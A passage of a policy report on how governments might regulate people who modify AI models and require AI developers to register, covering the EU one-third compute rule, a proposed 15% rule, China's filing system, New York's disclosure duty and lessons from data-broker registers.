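| Control of the weights | The modifier holds a copy of the model | Can seem unfair to open models; misses changes made through an online service |
| Compute used for the change | Above a fixed amount, or a share of the original training compute | Misses cheap changes, including the removal of safeguards; developers can stop just below the line |
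| Amount of data | More than a set number of examples | Misses small datasets and changes other than fine-tuning |
| Type of data | Any data on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Hard to separate from ordinary science |
| Type of change | Any alteration to safety features | Does not reflect how large the change is; new techniques may fall outside the definition |
| Gain in ability | New skills, or much better benchmark scores | Someone has to test the model, and can do so only after the change |

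Tests based on size, compute or amount of data are the easiest to apply, but they mostly select the wrong developers. They pick out well-funded developers making large changes, while a dangerous change can be small and cheap. A test based on how much the model's abilities improved would follow risk more closely but cost more to apply. It would also miss a developer who only removed safeguards, because the model would have no new abilities.

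A rule based on the type of data may work better for image models than for biology models. An official can usually recognise a collection of nude photographs, but can't easily say where ordinary virology ends and weapons research begins. A rule on nude photographs would still need an exception for medical and artistic uses.

### Duties on the original developer

A government could instead require the original developer to limit the risks from later changes. The developer could test the effects of likely modifications, vet customers who want to fine-tune the model, monitor their use, and cut off anyone who breaks the rules. It could also leave a safety margin, or "buffer", by treating a model as dangerous slightly before it becomes so, because modifications will add to its abilities. Many large companies already do some of this, and such a law would cover far fewer firms than one aimed at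 modifiers.

Similarly, the EU's rules on chemicals that people can turn into explosives require sellers to check that a buyer has a legitimate purpose and to report suspicious purchases.

A regulator may have no power over the person who modified the model. A company could also set up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning that the law forbids the parent to do, unless the law covers both. Developers who fear punishment may ban useful modifications along with dangerous ones, or store large amounts of customers' private data to show that they are monitoring use.

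Another proposal is to cap the compute that customers may use for fine-tuning, for instance at 10% of the original training compute. For the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that would allow fine-tuning on 1.5 trillion tokens. The cap could prevent a rival from retraining the model on a large scale, but it would not affect a hobbyist using 10 million tokens.

Most of these measures work only while the developer keeps the model on its own servers. A developer that publishes the weights can still test the model before release, choose its training data, publish warnings and write licence terms, although licence terms will not stop someone who intends to break them.

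### Guidance and lawsuits

The mildest option is to leave regulation as it is and publish voluntary guidance. Williams and colleagues suggest that modifiers should choose models with clear documentation and rules on use, record what they change, and hold back a model that seems riskier unless they can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Guidance is quick to produce, but many small developers will not read it, and a malicious one has no reason to follow it.

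Tort law, which lets people sue over harm caused by carelessness, already applies to developers who modify someone else's model. It can deal with dangers that nobody foresaw, and it costs a harmless developer very little. But a victim has to prove that a developer was careless and that the carelessness caused the harm, usually without access to records of how the model was built or changed. A legislature could help by making courts presume that a developer is responsible unless it shows otherwise, though someone would still have to identify who modified the model.

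Williams and colleagues recommend combining these approaches in stages. Governments should issue guidance now, and any law that regulates original developers should require them to consider how others might modify their models. Officials should investigate whether modified models are causing real harm, and impose duties on modifiers only if the other measures prove insufficient.

They sketch what those duties might look like. A modifier would be covered only if the original model was already regulated, and only if one of two further conditions applied:

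- the modifier knowingly altered the model's safeguards in a significant way;
- the modifier had some other reason to think that the risk might be unacceptable, such as a warning from the original developer, a large gain in a dangerous skill or heavy use of compute.

The developer who modified the model would then have to register and show either that the change did not raise risk to an unacceptable level or that new precautions dealt with that risk.

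The safeguards condition is the best part of this proposal because it applies no matter how little compute someone uses. A person who deliberately removes safeguards is unlikely to register, but failing to register would be much easier to prove in court than a risk of catastrophe.

However, the requirement that the original model be regulated leaves a large gap. A law that covered only models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP would not apply to changes to the 8-billion-parameter model, or to Stable Diffusion, whose first version took less than a hundredth of that compute. The proposal suits catastrophic risks from advanced models, but a government would need a separate rule for undressing tools.

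### The EU's one-third rule

Under the EU AI Act, modifying a general-purpose model can produce a new one, but the Act does not specify when the modifier becomes a "provider" with its own legal duties. The European Commission (2025) tried to settle this in guidelines under which a modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than one third of the original model's training compute.

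The rule hardly affects small developers. Fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens takes:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ = 4.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

The original training took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, so the line is:

(7.2 × 10²³) ÷ 3 = 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP

A modifier who trains a model on 10 million tokens is below the compute threshold by a factor of 500,000. The number of parameters is the same in both calculations, so only the number of tokens matters. The original developer used 15 trillion tokens, and a modifier would have to use more than a third of that, or 5 trillion, to cross the threshold. Renting the chips would cost about $330,000, compared with a few dollars for 10 million tokens.

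The Commission chose a relative compute threshold because fine-tuning a larger model on the same data takes more compute. Under a fixed threshold, people who modify large models would face stricter treatment than people who make the same change to small ones.

If a modifier can't find out or estimate how much compute the original developer used, the cutoff is one third of the relevant EU threshold. That is about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model and 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for one with systemic risk. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this cutoff is about one seventh of the normal one, but the hobbyist's compute would still be almost 70,000 times below it.

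A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only the modification, including the new training data. It also needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the data it added. The duties are much heavier if the original model poses systemic risk, because the modified version then counts as posing systemic risk too, and the modifier takes on all the extra duties of that status. Chips for a modification of that size would normally cost at least $4.6 million, so hobbyists will not take on these duties by accident.

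The Commission admits that few modifications may meet the test today and describes it as mainly forward-looking. The rule works very well at sparing small developers from paperwork, but it has a serious weakness as a safety rule, because the share of compute roughly measures how much further training a model received but not what it learned. Merging two models or editing the weights directly uses almost no training compute, so neither would meet the test, whatever the result.

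In principle, the European Commission could still act against a dangerous change that takes little compute. The guidelines call the one-third figure "indicative", and removing the safeguards of a very capable model could significantly change its systemic risk. The guidelines are also not legally binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But the Commission's *General FAQ* presents the one-third figure as the specific condition for becoming a provider and says that most fine-tuning will not meet it, so a hobbyist could reasonably rely on that.

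A small firm can also become a provider without modifying a model. If a developer outside the EU clearly forbids the use of its model in the EU, and an American start-up sells an app there with the model built in, the start-up counts as the model's provider under the Commission's guidelines, although it may know little about how the model was trained. A modifier below the one-third threshold can still have duties under the Act's separate rules for AI systems, for example if it sells software for screening job applicants.

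### The proposed 15% rule

Biden's 2023 executive order did not specify whether fine-tuning counted towards its threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. A company could have trained a model to just below the threshold, then continued training it and called the extra work fine-tuning. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) suggested counting fine-tuning once it exceeded 15% of the original training compute, whether in one round or several.

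They did not want to count all fine-tuning because it is so common. When they wrote, Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone. Instead, they looked for the smallest amount of extra training that makes a detectable difference to a model's general ability.

Their calculation uses a scaling law from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla research, in which a model's error falls in proportion to C⁻⁰·¹⁵, where C is training compute. Measurements of the error vary by about 1%, so they treated a 2% fall as a real improvement. The compute must then grow by a factor of:

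0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

This is an increase of 14.4%, which they rounded up to 15%.

The figure is a reasonable estimate of when extra general training becomes noticeable, but a poor guide to danger. The scaling law describes training on broad data, but carefully chosen data can improve a particular skill with far less compute. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge an exception, a fine-tuning method that greatly improved a model using only 0.1% to 1% of its original compute. Losing its safeguards can also make a model more dangerous without improving its general ability.

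The table shows who each rule would cover if someone other than the original developer did the extra training. The second column shows whether the modifier becomes a provider in the EU, and the third shows whether the modified model passes an American-style threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Original model and extra training | EU one-third rule | 15% rule with a 10²⁶ threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 billion parameters, 10 million more tokens (0.00007% of the original compute) | Not a provider | Extra compute does not count |
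| 8 billion parameters, 3 trillion more tokens (20%) | Not a provider | Counts, but the total is far below 10²⁶ |
| 8 billion parameters, 6 trillion more tokens (40%) | Provider | Counts, but the total is far below 10²⁶ |
| 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, then 1.5 × 10²⁵ more (17%) | Not a provider | Passes the threshold |
| 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, then 4 × 10²⁵ more (57%) | Provider of a model with systemic risk | Passes the threshold |

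The 15% rule would therefore cover large laboratories that stop just short of a threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos write that it would also cover models first trained with 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but such a model would need another 8.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to reach the threshold, more than five times its original training compute. The one-third rule would cover companies that do a second round of large-scale training on someone else's model. Neither rule would affect the long tail of small developers, and that would barely change if the EU replaced one-third with 15%. A developer modifying the 8-billion-parameter model would then have to train it on 2.25 trillion tokens, instead of 5 trillion, before the rule applied.

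Trump revoked the order that the proposal was meant to fix. The proposal could still be useful to California or New York if developers there began to split training between an original model and a large "fine-tuning" run.

### What the EU waives for open-source models

The EU AI Act gives some providers of open models lighter duties. They do not have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or for developers who build on the model, and a provider outside the EU does not need to appoint a representative there. All of these providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The Commission reasons that publishing a model reveals a lot about how it works but not necessarily what its developer trained it on.

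To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, and the licence must let anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model without paying. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research, forbids redistribution or requires a separate agreement once a product has a certain number of users. The developer also loses the exemption if it offers the model only on its own site and charges for access or shows advertisements there.

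Many open-weight models may therefore not be open-source in the Act's sense. Moonshot, for example, released the weights of its Kimi K3 model under a licence that *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* calls restrictive. Whether such a licence qualifies depends on what it restricts. The European Commission allows developers to verify users' identities for security and to forbid particular uses that would seriously endanger the public, so a developer can take some precautions without losing the exemption.

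The exemption ends when a model poses systemic risk, and its provider then has the full set of duties, even if the model is free and open to everyone. A developer cannot avoid these duties by pointing to its safeguards, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way to manage systemic risk and not as evidence that the model has none.

The exemption makes no difference to most modifiers, because they are too far below the one-third threshold to count as providers. It matters more to smaller model makers. A university that trained the 8-billion-parameter model from scratch would exceed the EU's lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP, but could avoid most of the paperwork by publishing the model under a suitable licence. The exemption may leave app makers with less information about the limits of an open model than they would get about a proprietary one.

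### Whether open-weight developers should answer for later changes

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have made original developers partly responsible for what others did to their models. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and costing over $100 million. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, fine-tuning one of these with at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, at a cost of over $10 million, would have created a new covered model. Any smaller change would have produced a "derivative". The bill would have required the original developer to take reasonable care that neither its model nor the derivatives created an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm.

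The main argument for this approach is that the original developer makes one decision that affects every later copy. Perhaps a few dozen developers make advanced open-weight models, while many thousands of people modify them. The original developers also know that people will try to remove safeguards, and they cannot correct a mistake by recalling the model. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has warned that the growing hacking abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports.

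Open-source advocates reply that nobody can predict everything that strangers will do with a model. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, made this objection to SB 1047 in 2024 and warned that the bill would harm universities and small companies that depend on open models. Andrew Ng, another AI researcher, compared a model to an electric motor, which someone can put in a blender or a guided bomb. He argued that governments should regulate the harmful product rather than the general technology.

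Liability is also a greater burden for open developers than for closed ones. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues pointed out in *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (2024) that an open developer has no control over later users, so the same legal responsibility could push it to stop publishing weights. Researchers and small firms would then lose the benefits of open weights, which AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) lists as private hosting, adaptation to specific tasks, open collaboration and some kinds of safety research.

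These replies are convincing against a rule that would make a developer liable for anything anyone does with its model. They are weaker against a duty to take reasonable precautions before release, because some modifications are easy to foresee and a developer can test for them. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger one to make it as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and found that even this version did not reach the capability level OpenAI classes as high risk. A legislature could require a similar test for the most capable open-weight models. Few small developers could carry it out, but a compute threshold would exempt most of them.

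Ng's comparison also works better for some harms than for others. A government can ban undressing apps without restricting every image model, just as it can ban bombs without restricting motors. But if a model lets many people attack computer networks, a government that waits for a harmful product to appear may have no time to respond.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Developers of open-weight models can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so there is less for a modifier to unlock. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks before the open release, then measured the effect using its in-house test of exploiting real software flaws.

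| Model | Share of tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of its improvement over Kimi K3. The effect was probably so small because hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. AISI later found that the released model performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, on three simulated computer networks.

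Removing data may work better where the dangerous knowledge is more specialised. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text about biological threats from the training data of small language models. This filtering did not noticeably harm the models' other abilities, and it withstood more than ten times as much hostile fine-tuning as earlier defences added after training. It did not fully prevent misuse, because the models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt.

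Moonshot removed the material voluntarily, and the benefit depends on whether other developers do the same. An attacker who wants an open model for hacking can download DeepSeek's, which scored higher on Moonshot's test. A legal duty to remove such material would therefore have to cover all the leading open-weight developers, several of which are in China. The EU AI Act applies to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, and the Commission counts uploading a model to a public repository as doing so. But collecting a fine from a developer with no office or assets in Europe would be much harder.

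## Registers, filings and licences

Regulators can enforce compute thresholds, size thresholds and rules on modifiers only if they can identify and contact the developer. Governments can get names and addresses by requiring developers to report to an authority, under conditions that range from very light to very strict.

### Four instruments

The main difference between notification, registration, filing with review and licensing is how much the authority does with the information a developer sends.

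| Instrument | What the developer submits | What the authority checks | What is public | What happens to those who do not appear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notification | A short report of an event, such as a large training run | Usually nothing before the work continues | Often nothing | A fine, if the authority finds out |
| Registration | Name, contact details and basic facts about the product | Whether the form is complete | A list of names, with some details | A fine, often for each day of delay |
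| Filing with review | Documents and test results | Whether they meet a set standard | A list of accepted services | Removal of the service, sometimes a fine |
| Licensing | An application with evidence of safety or competence | Whether the activity should go ahead, and on what conditions | Usually the licence holders | Closure, fines or prosecution |

The EU requires developers to notify the Commission about any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Medicines require a licence, so a company may not sell a new drug until a regulator has judged the evidence for it. The MONITOR Act, now before Congress, would do something similar to this licensing for the most advanced AI models.

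To identify which instrument a law uses, it is more useful to ask whether a developer may start before the authority replies, and whether the authority can refuse, than to rely on the official name. New York calls its registration a "disclosure statement", and China calls a demanding review a "filing".

Reviewing services also costs the state far more than keeping a list of them. Suppose an official needs 20 hours to review one service and works 1,650 hours a year. Reviewing a thousand services would take about 12 officials a full year, and reviewing the 3 million public models on Hugging Face would take more than 36,000. Any system that covers the many small developers therefore has to rely on notification or registration for most of them and save review for a small minority.

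### China's two filings

China runs the most extensive system of AI filings. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, describe a "dual filing" requirement for providers of generative AI, who must file their algorithm with the central Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and the service itself with the CAC's provincial office. A product with no generative function needs only the algorithm filing.

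Both duties apply to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities", meaning roughly that they could influence what many people think or do. The phrase appears in the March 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose short videos or rank search results. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a guide from the law firm Han Kun, explains that in January 2023 rules on synthetic media extended the algorithm filing to firms that supply the technology behind someone else's service. Officials read the phrase broadly, so a chatbot or image generator open to the Chinese public will usually qualify. The rules don't exempt small firms, but a company that uses a model only internally doesn't have to file.

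A provider with its own generative model goes through these steps:

1. It enters its identity, the type of algorithm and a self-assessment in the CAC's online system, within ten working days of starting the service. The CAC has 30 working days to accept a complete filing or explain a refusal.
2. It tests its training data and its model and sends the results to the provincial office with an application form, the user agreement, its instructions to data labellers, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
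3. The provincial office checks the documents, tries out the model and passes the case to the central CAC.
4. The CAC adds the service to a public list, and the provider displays the model's name and filing number in the product.

A 2024 technical standard, TC260-003, set the tests for the second step, and a similar national standard replaced it in November 2025. The 2024 version includes these requirements:

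- Reviewers read at least 4,000 random samples of the training data and find at least 96% acceptable.
- The keyword list has at least 10,000 entries.
- The model gives acceptable answers to at least 90% of 1,000 or more test questions.
- It refuses at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones.

The provider writes its own question bank, so it can tune the model to pass, although officials also test the model with their own questions. The first group of risks in the standard is political and includes content that violates "core socialist values". Other groups cover discrimination, privacy and unreliable answers. Because a Chinese filing combines censorship with product safety, its acceptance is weak evidence of whether a model would pass a purely technical review.

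The rules set no deadline for the generative AI filing. Practitioners usually tell clients to allow three to six months, which is a long time for a start-up with no income.

Small app makers often have an easier route. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* explains that an app registers with a local office instead of the national body if it calls an already filed model through an API (a connection that lets one program use another). The upstream developer has already tested the model, so local registration mostly identifies the app and the model behind it. A developer who fine-tunes an open-weight model and runs the result generally can't use this route. The system therefore pushes small firms to build on a large company's model, which makes them easier to supervise and more dependent on their supplier.

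By the end of 2025, 748 generative AI services in China had completed the national filing and 435 apps or functions had registered locally, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Digital Policy Alert gives totals of 796 and 481 for 28 February 2026. Its *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* lists another 72 filings and 49 registrations for March and April, bringing the totals to about 868 and 530.

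These totals are very small compared with the number of companies. MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026* reports that China gained 55,000 generative AI companies in that period, 28% more than a year earlier. Yet filings slowed, from 446 in all of 2025 to 120 in the first four months of 2026. Many of the new companies probably serve only business customers, never launch a product or have nothing that needs filing, so the gap does not measure evasion. But the CAC's removal campaigns keep finding unfiled products, so some providers clearly do skip the process, though there is no public estimate of how many.

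A provider that fails to file mainly risks having to take its product offline. The 2022 rules also allow fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000) if the provider refuses to correct the problem or the case is serious. The James Madison Institute, an American free-market think tank, argues that China turned a registration process into licensing and gained a veto over which AI products its citizens can use. That fairly describes the national filing for a developer with its own model. Local registration is much closer to a register, and it reaches small firms most easily.

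### The EU database of high-risk systems

The EU AI Act takes a lighter approach, requiring providers to enter their high-risk AI systems in a public database before putting them on the market. The Commission runs the database but does not have to approve the entries.

The database covers systems for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as screening job applicants, marking exams and judging whether someone can repay a loan. A provider gives its contact details, the system's name and purpose, a short description of the system's data and how it works, the countries where it is available, and instructions for use. Public authorities must also register their use of these systems. Entries on policing, migration and border control go into a section that the public can't see, and systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers.

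Some systems on the Annex III list pose little risk, so the Act lets a provider decide that its own product is not high-risk. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act* gives the example of a system that does preparatory work before a human steps in and poses no risk to people's rights or wellbeing. A tool that only sorts job applications by date might qualify, but a tool that profiles the applicants always counts as high-risk. Under the original Act, a provider that exempts its own product still has to register it and summarise its reasons.

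The Commission tried to remove this duty through the Digital Omnibus, the 2026 revision of the Act. Its November 2025 proposal would have ended registration for systems that providers do not consider high-risk, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced Proposal for Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. Taylor Wessing reports that the EU's data protection bodies objected that this would undermine accountability and public trust. The duty appears to have survived. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* describes the deal of 7 May 2026 as requiring providers to register, and the Council adopted the regulation on 29 June.

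The data protection bodies had the better argument. If the database lists only providers who say they have a high-risk system, one that wrongly exempts itself is very hard to find. A two-line entry explaining the exemption at least gives an inspector something to search for, and an honest firm can write it quickly.

The database can't yet show how well this works. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, the Slovenian regulator's guide, says the obligations for Annex III systems, including registration, apply from 2 December 2027. Firms were also still waiting for final advice on which systems count when the Omnibus came out in July 2026, because the Commission's classification guidelines were only a draft, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

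Once the registration duty applies, it will cover very small developers. A two-person firm that sells software for ranking job applicants will have to register, just as a multinational will. But the register covers only particular uses, so the makers of undressing tools, voice-cloning apps and most companion chatbots will not appear on it, and neither will hobbyists who upload a modified image model.

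### American proposals and New York's filing duty

In July 2023, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and the publisher Tim O'Reilly proposed that developers of large models disclose key facts about them to the government. Their Carnegie Endowment essay, *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, argued that officials cannot decide what to regulate without knowing which models exist and who controls them.

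Elliot McKernon, Gwyn Glasser, Deric Cheng and Hadfield proposed a more detailed register in *AI Model Registries* (2024). It would record a frontier model's architecture, its size, the compute and data used in training, and the results of safety evaluations, while keeping commercially sensitive details confidential. The main enforcement measure would be a requirement that other businesses use only registered models, with fines as a secondary measure.

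This enforcement method is the most useful idea in the proposal. A developer abroad may ignore a fine, but it loses customers if hospitals, banks and app makers can't legally use its model. The method works less well on a developer without business customers, such as someone who releases a free model that people run at home.

Both proposals concern the largest models, so neither targets small developers. A small firm whose app runs on another developer's model would mostly use the register to check that the model is listed. A government could extend the same rule to smaller models, but each app maker would then need to know whether a modified copy of a registered model requires its own entry. More than 180 new Qwen derivatives appear each day, so this question would come up often.

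New York has gone further than the other states in requiring registration by law. From 1 January 2027, the statute *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026) bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The developer must give its names and addresses, three contacts and a list of owners. A private company must name everyone who holds a stake of 5% or more, or held one in the past five years, while a public company must name only holders of 50% or more.

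The statement expires after two years, or sooner if the model changes hands or the information changes materially. The new office in the Department of Financial Services publishes the list of developers, without contact details, and charges those developers for its running costs. After a hearing, a company that fails to file or to correct false information may face a penalty of $1,000 a day. Over a year that is $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of any company the duty covers.

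Only companies with revenue above $500 million have to file, so the requirement covers no small developers. The statute requires information about the company but not about what its models can do, though the office may ask for more. Because the few companies that must file are well known, officials could find most of the required information online, except for the ownership details and a named contact.

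### The federal arrangement

President Trump's June 2026 executive order on AI security set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities and a "voluntary framework" for sharing frontier models with the government. Just Security points out that the order disclaims any mandatory licence, and that the administration could not lawfully have created one without authority from an existing or new statute.

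The Brennan Center (2026) describes a "chaotic federal ban" in June 2026 on foreigners using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The Trump administration also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Two people told CNBC that by July the administration was deciding which companies could use new frontier models, a choice the developers had previously made (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official denied that the government approves releases.

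The framework has stayed secret. The Center for American Progress says in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that officials reportedly completed the framework in early August but declined to publish it, and calls it "voluntary" in name only. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) also called the arrangement de facto licensing and asked which models it covered and who had access to the framework.

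The label partly fits, because a leading developer can no longer assume it can release a model without the government's consent. But this arrangement has no public criteria, deadline or right of appeal, whereas an ordinary licence has published criteria and usually the other two. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes the wider pattern as case-by-case intervention without clear rules.

From what is publicly known, the framework applies only to "covered frontier models", so small developers have nothing to submit. The framework can still affect them. If officials choose the first customers for a new model, a start-up that builds on it may have to wait while better-connected rivals get access.

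### What data-broker registers achieve

The closest precedent for registering many obscure technology firms is the state registration of data brokers, businesses that collect and sell personal information about people they have no direct relationship with. Some brokers are large, but many are small firms the public has never heard of. Vermont opened the first state register in 2019, and California followed in 2020.

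| | Vermont | California |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Registered brokers, June 2026 | 283 | 581 |
| Annual fee | Rising from $100 to $900 | Rising from $6,000 to $9,500 |
| Fine for not registering | Rising from $50 a day, capped at $10,000 a year, to $200 a day with no cap | $200 a day |
| Brokers in other registers but missing from this one, April 2025 | 309 | 291 |

The last row comes from *Why Are Hundreds of Data Brokers not Registering with States?* (2025), by Privacy Rights Clearinghouse and the Electronic Frontier Foundation. The two groups combined records from Vermont, California, Texas and Oregon and found 750 distinct brokers. About 39% were missing from California's register and 41% from Vermont's.

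A broker missing from a register has not necessarily broken the law, as the two groups acknowledge. A firm that sells only Texans' data does not have to register in California, and a firm listed in 2020 may have left the business. The comparison also leaves out brokers that have never registered anywhere, which may include the worst ones.

Vermont officials don't seem to know how many brokers should be on the list. In a hearing that Golden Dome VT (2026) transcribed, assistant attorney general Todd Daloz guessed that 400 to 500 brokers had registered and that about twice as many should have. *H.211 (Act 138)*, a note by the legislature's fiscal office (Moore, 2026), gives an official count of only 283. Daloz may have been including lapsed entries, since The Record once found 257 active brokers in Vermont but 707 of any status. Only about a third of the brokers that should register do so if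 the true total is 800 to 1,000, or half if Daloz was right only about the ratio.

California has a similar problem. In May 2026 the head of enforcement at its privacy agency, CalPrivacy, said he was "not convinced" that every data broker that should register had done so, as Bloomberg Government's *California Privacy Agency Ratchets Up Probes Into Data Brokers* (2026) reports.

#### Finding the missing firms

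Vermont finds unregistered data brokers through news reports, tips from privacy campaigners and cases shared with other states. Its lawyers also look for firms that stopped renewing their registration, and have begun to compare Vermont's register with those of other states. They then subpoena each firm to find out what it does. A company might reply within twenty minutes and promise to register, or it might never reply. The state can sue, but officials told the committee that this is slow.

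This work takes staff, and the fees from a small register pay for very few. Vermont's 283 brokers each paid $100 a year, for a total of $28,300. The new fee raises that total to $254,700. The new law also requires each broker to hold a $20,000 bond, from which Vermont hopes to collect late penalties without going to court.

Enforcement seems to prompt firms to register. Bloomberg Law's *California Privacy Agency Sees Surge in Data Broker Sign-Ups* (2026) describes a steady rise in registrations after CalPrivacy created a strike force to investigate data brokers. But a new deletion system was also about to start, so the strike force may not fully explain the rise.

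California's fines for failing to register are modest:

| Company | Fine | Equivalent at $200 a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LocateSmarter | $30,600 | 153 days |
| SalesIntel Research | $36,400 | 182 days |
| Datamasters | $45,000 | 225 days |
| S&P Global | $62,600 | 313 days |

CalPrivacy (2026) announced the SalesIntel fine, and Wyrick Robbins' *CalPrivacy's Latest Data Broker Crackdown* reports the two largest fines. S&P Global, a large financial data company, apparently missed the registration deadline because of an administrative error. Datamasters was a small marketing firm that sold lists of people with Alzheimer's disease, among others. The fine depends on how long a firm stayed off the register, so S&P Global paid more than Datamasters, even though Datamasters' product was far more harmful. A regulator needs other rules to punish the harm. LocateSmarter, for instance, paid a further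 $79,890 for privacy violations, according to Orrick (2026).

A daily fine has to be large compared with the fee. If a firm compares only the money, registering is the cheaper choice when the chance p of being caught in a given year satisfies:

p > fee ÷ (fee + annual fine)

At $200 a day, a broker penalised for a year without registering owes $73,000 plus the unpaid fee. With Vermont's new fee of $900, registering is cheaper on average if the yearly chance of a penalty exceeds 1.2%. In California the threshold is 7.6% with a fee of $6,000, and 11.5% once the fee rises to $9,500. CalPrivacy's *Board decisions* lists nine orders under the broker law between late November 2025 and late August 2026, or about 12 a year. If 200 brokers were evading the law, the yearly chance of a penalty would be about 6%, which is below both California thresholds, so a cynical broker could reasonably take the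 risk. Most firms are not that calculating, and customers may avoid a supplier that the state has fined. Even so, California funds its register with a fee that weakens the incentive to register.

#### What the register makes possible

A list of data brokers is of little use to most people, who would have to write to hundreds of firms to have their data deleted. In January 2026 California launched DROP, a website where a resident can ask every registered broker to delete their data. More than 300,000 people had signed up by June, according to CalPrivacy's *Privacy Momentum Builds* (2026), and brokers had to start processing the requests on 1 August. California officials told their Vermont counterparts that the system had cost just over $4 million to build.

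The register also collects information that no single customer could. Brokers must disclose whether they handle sensitive data, such as precise locations or immigration status, and whether they shared data with generative AI developers or foreign governments. CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026) warns that a wrong entry costs $200 a day, whether the broker lied or made a mistake.

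An AI register could work in a similar way. If researchers found that a popular image model produced sexual images of children, a regulator could warn the developer of every registered app that used the model and ask what each developer had done about it. Without a register, officials would have to find the apps one at a time.

### Whether small AI developers should register

The case for a register is that it makes later enforcement easier. Inspectors know where to start, and a developer who has given a working address can't easily claim that it never received a warning. If a regulator suspects that an unregistered app is causing harm, but documenting the harm will take a year, it can act on the failure to register in the meantime.

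One objection to registers is that honest firms sign up and the worst don't. The broker registers partly support this, since officials in both states still can't say how many firms are missing, seven years after Vermont started its register. AI developers would be harder to find than brokers, which have business customers and bank accounts. An anonymous author can upload a model from an account that needs only an email address. If the author lives abroad and earns nothing, a daily fine will have little effect.

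This objection is much weaker when someone else checks the register. China requires a filing number in the product, so an app store can look for the number without judging whether the app is safe. McKernon and colleagues' rule for business customers uses the same principle. A cloud provider that must already verify its customers could also ask for a registration number. The anonymous author of a free model would still avoid registering, but a person who offers that model through a website and takes card payments would find it harder to do so.

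Filing costs are another difficulty. A $9,500 fee is trivial for S&P Global but prohibitive for a student whose app earns $50 a month, and the staff time needed for China's tests costs far more. In *License to Sell* (2011), the economist Miriam Bruhn studied a reform in Mexico that cut the time to register a business from about a month to a couple of days. The number of registered businesses rose by 5% in the affected industries, and all of the increase came from former employees who started businesses. Owners who were already operating without registration were no more likely to register than before. Paperwork therefore deters newcomers, but making it easier doesn't by itself bring in the people who were avoiding it.

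Registration can be cheap and quick. When the US Federal Aviation Administration began registering hobbyists' drones in December 2015, it charged $5 to register online, and nearly 300,000 owners signed up in the first 30 days. An AI register for small developers could ask for a name, a contact address, the underlying model and the kind of service, which an app maker could supply in ten minutes.

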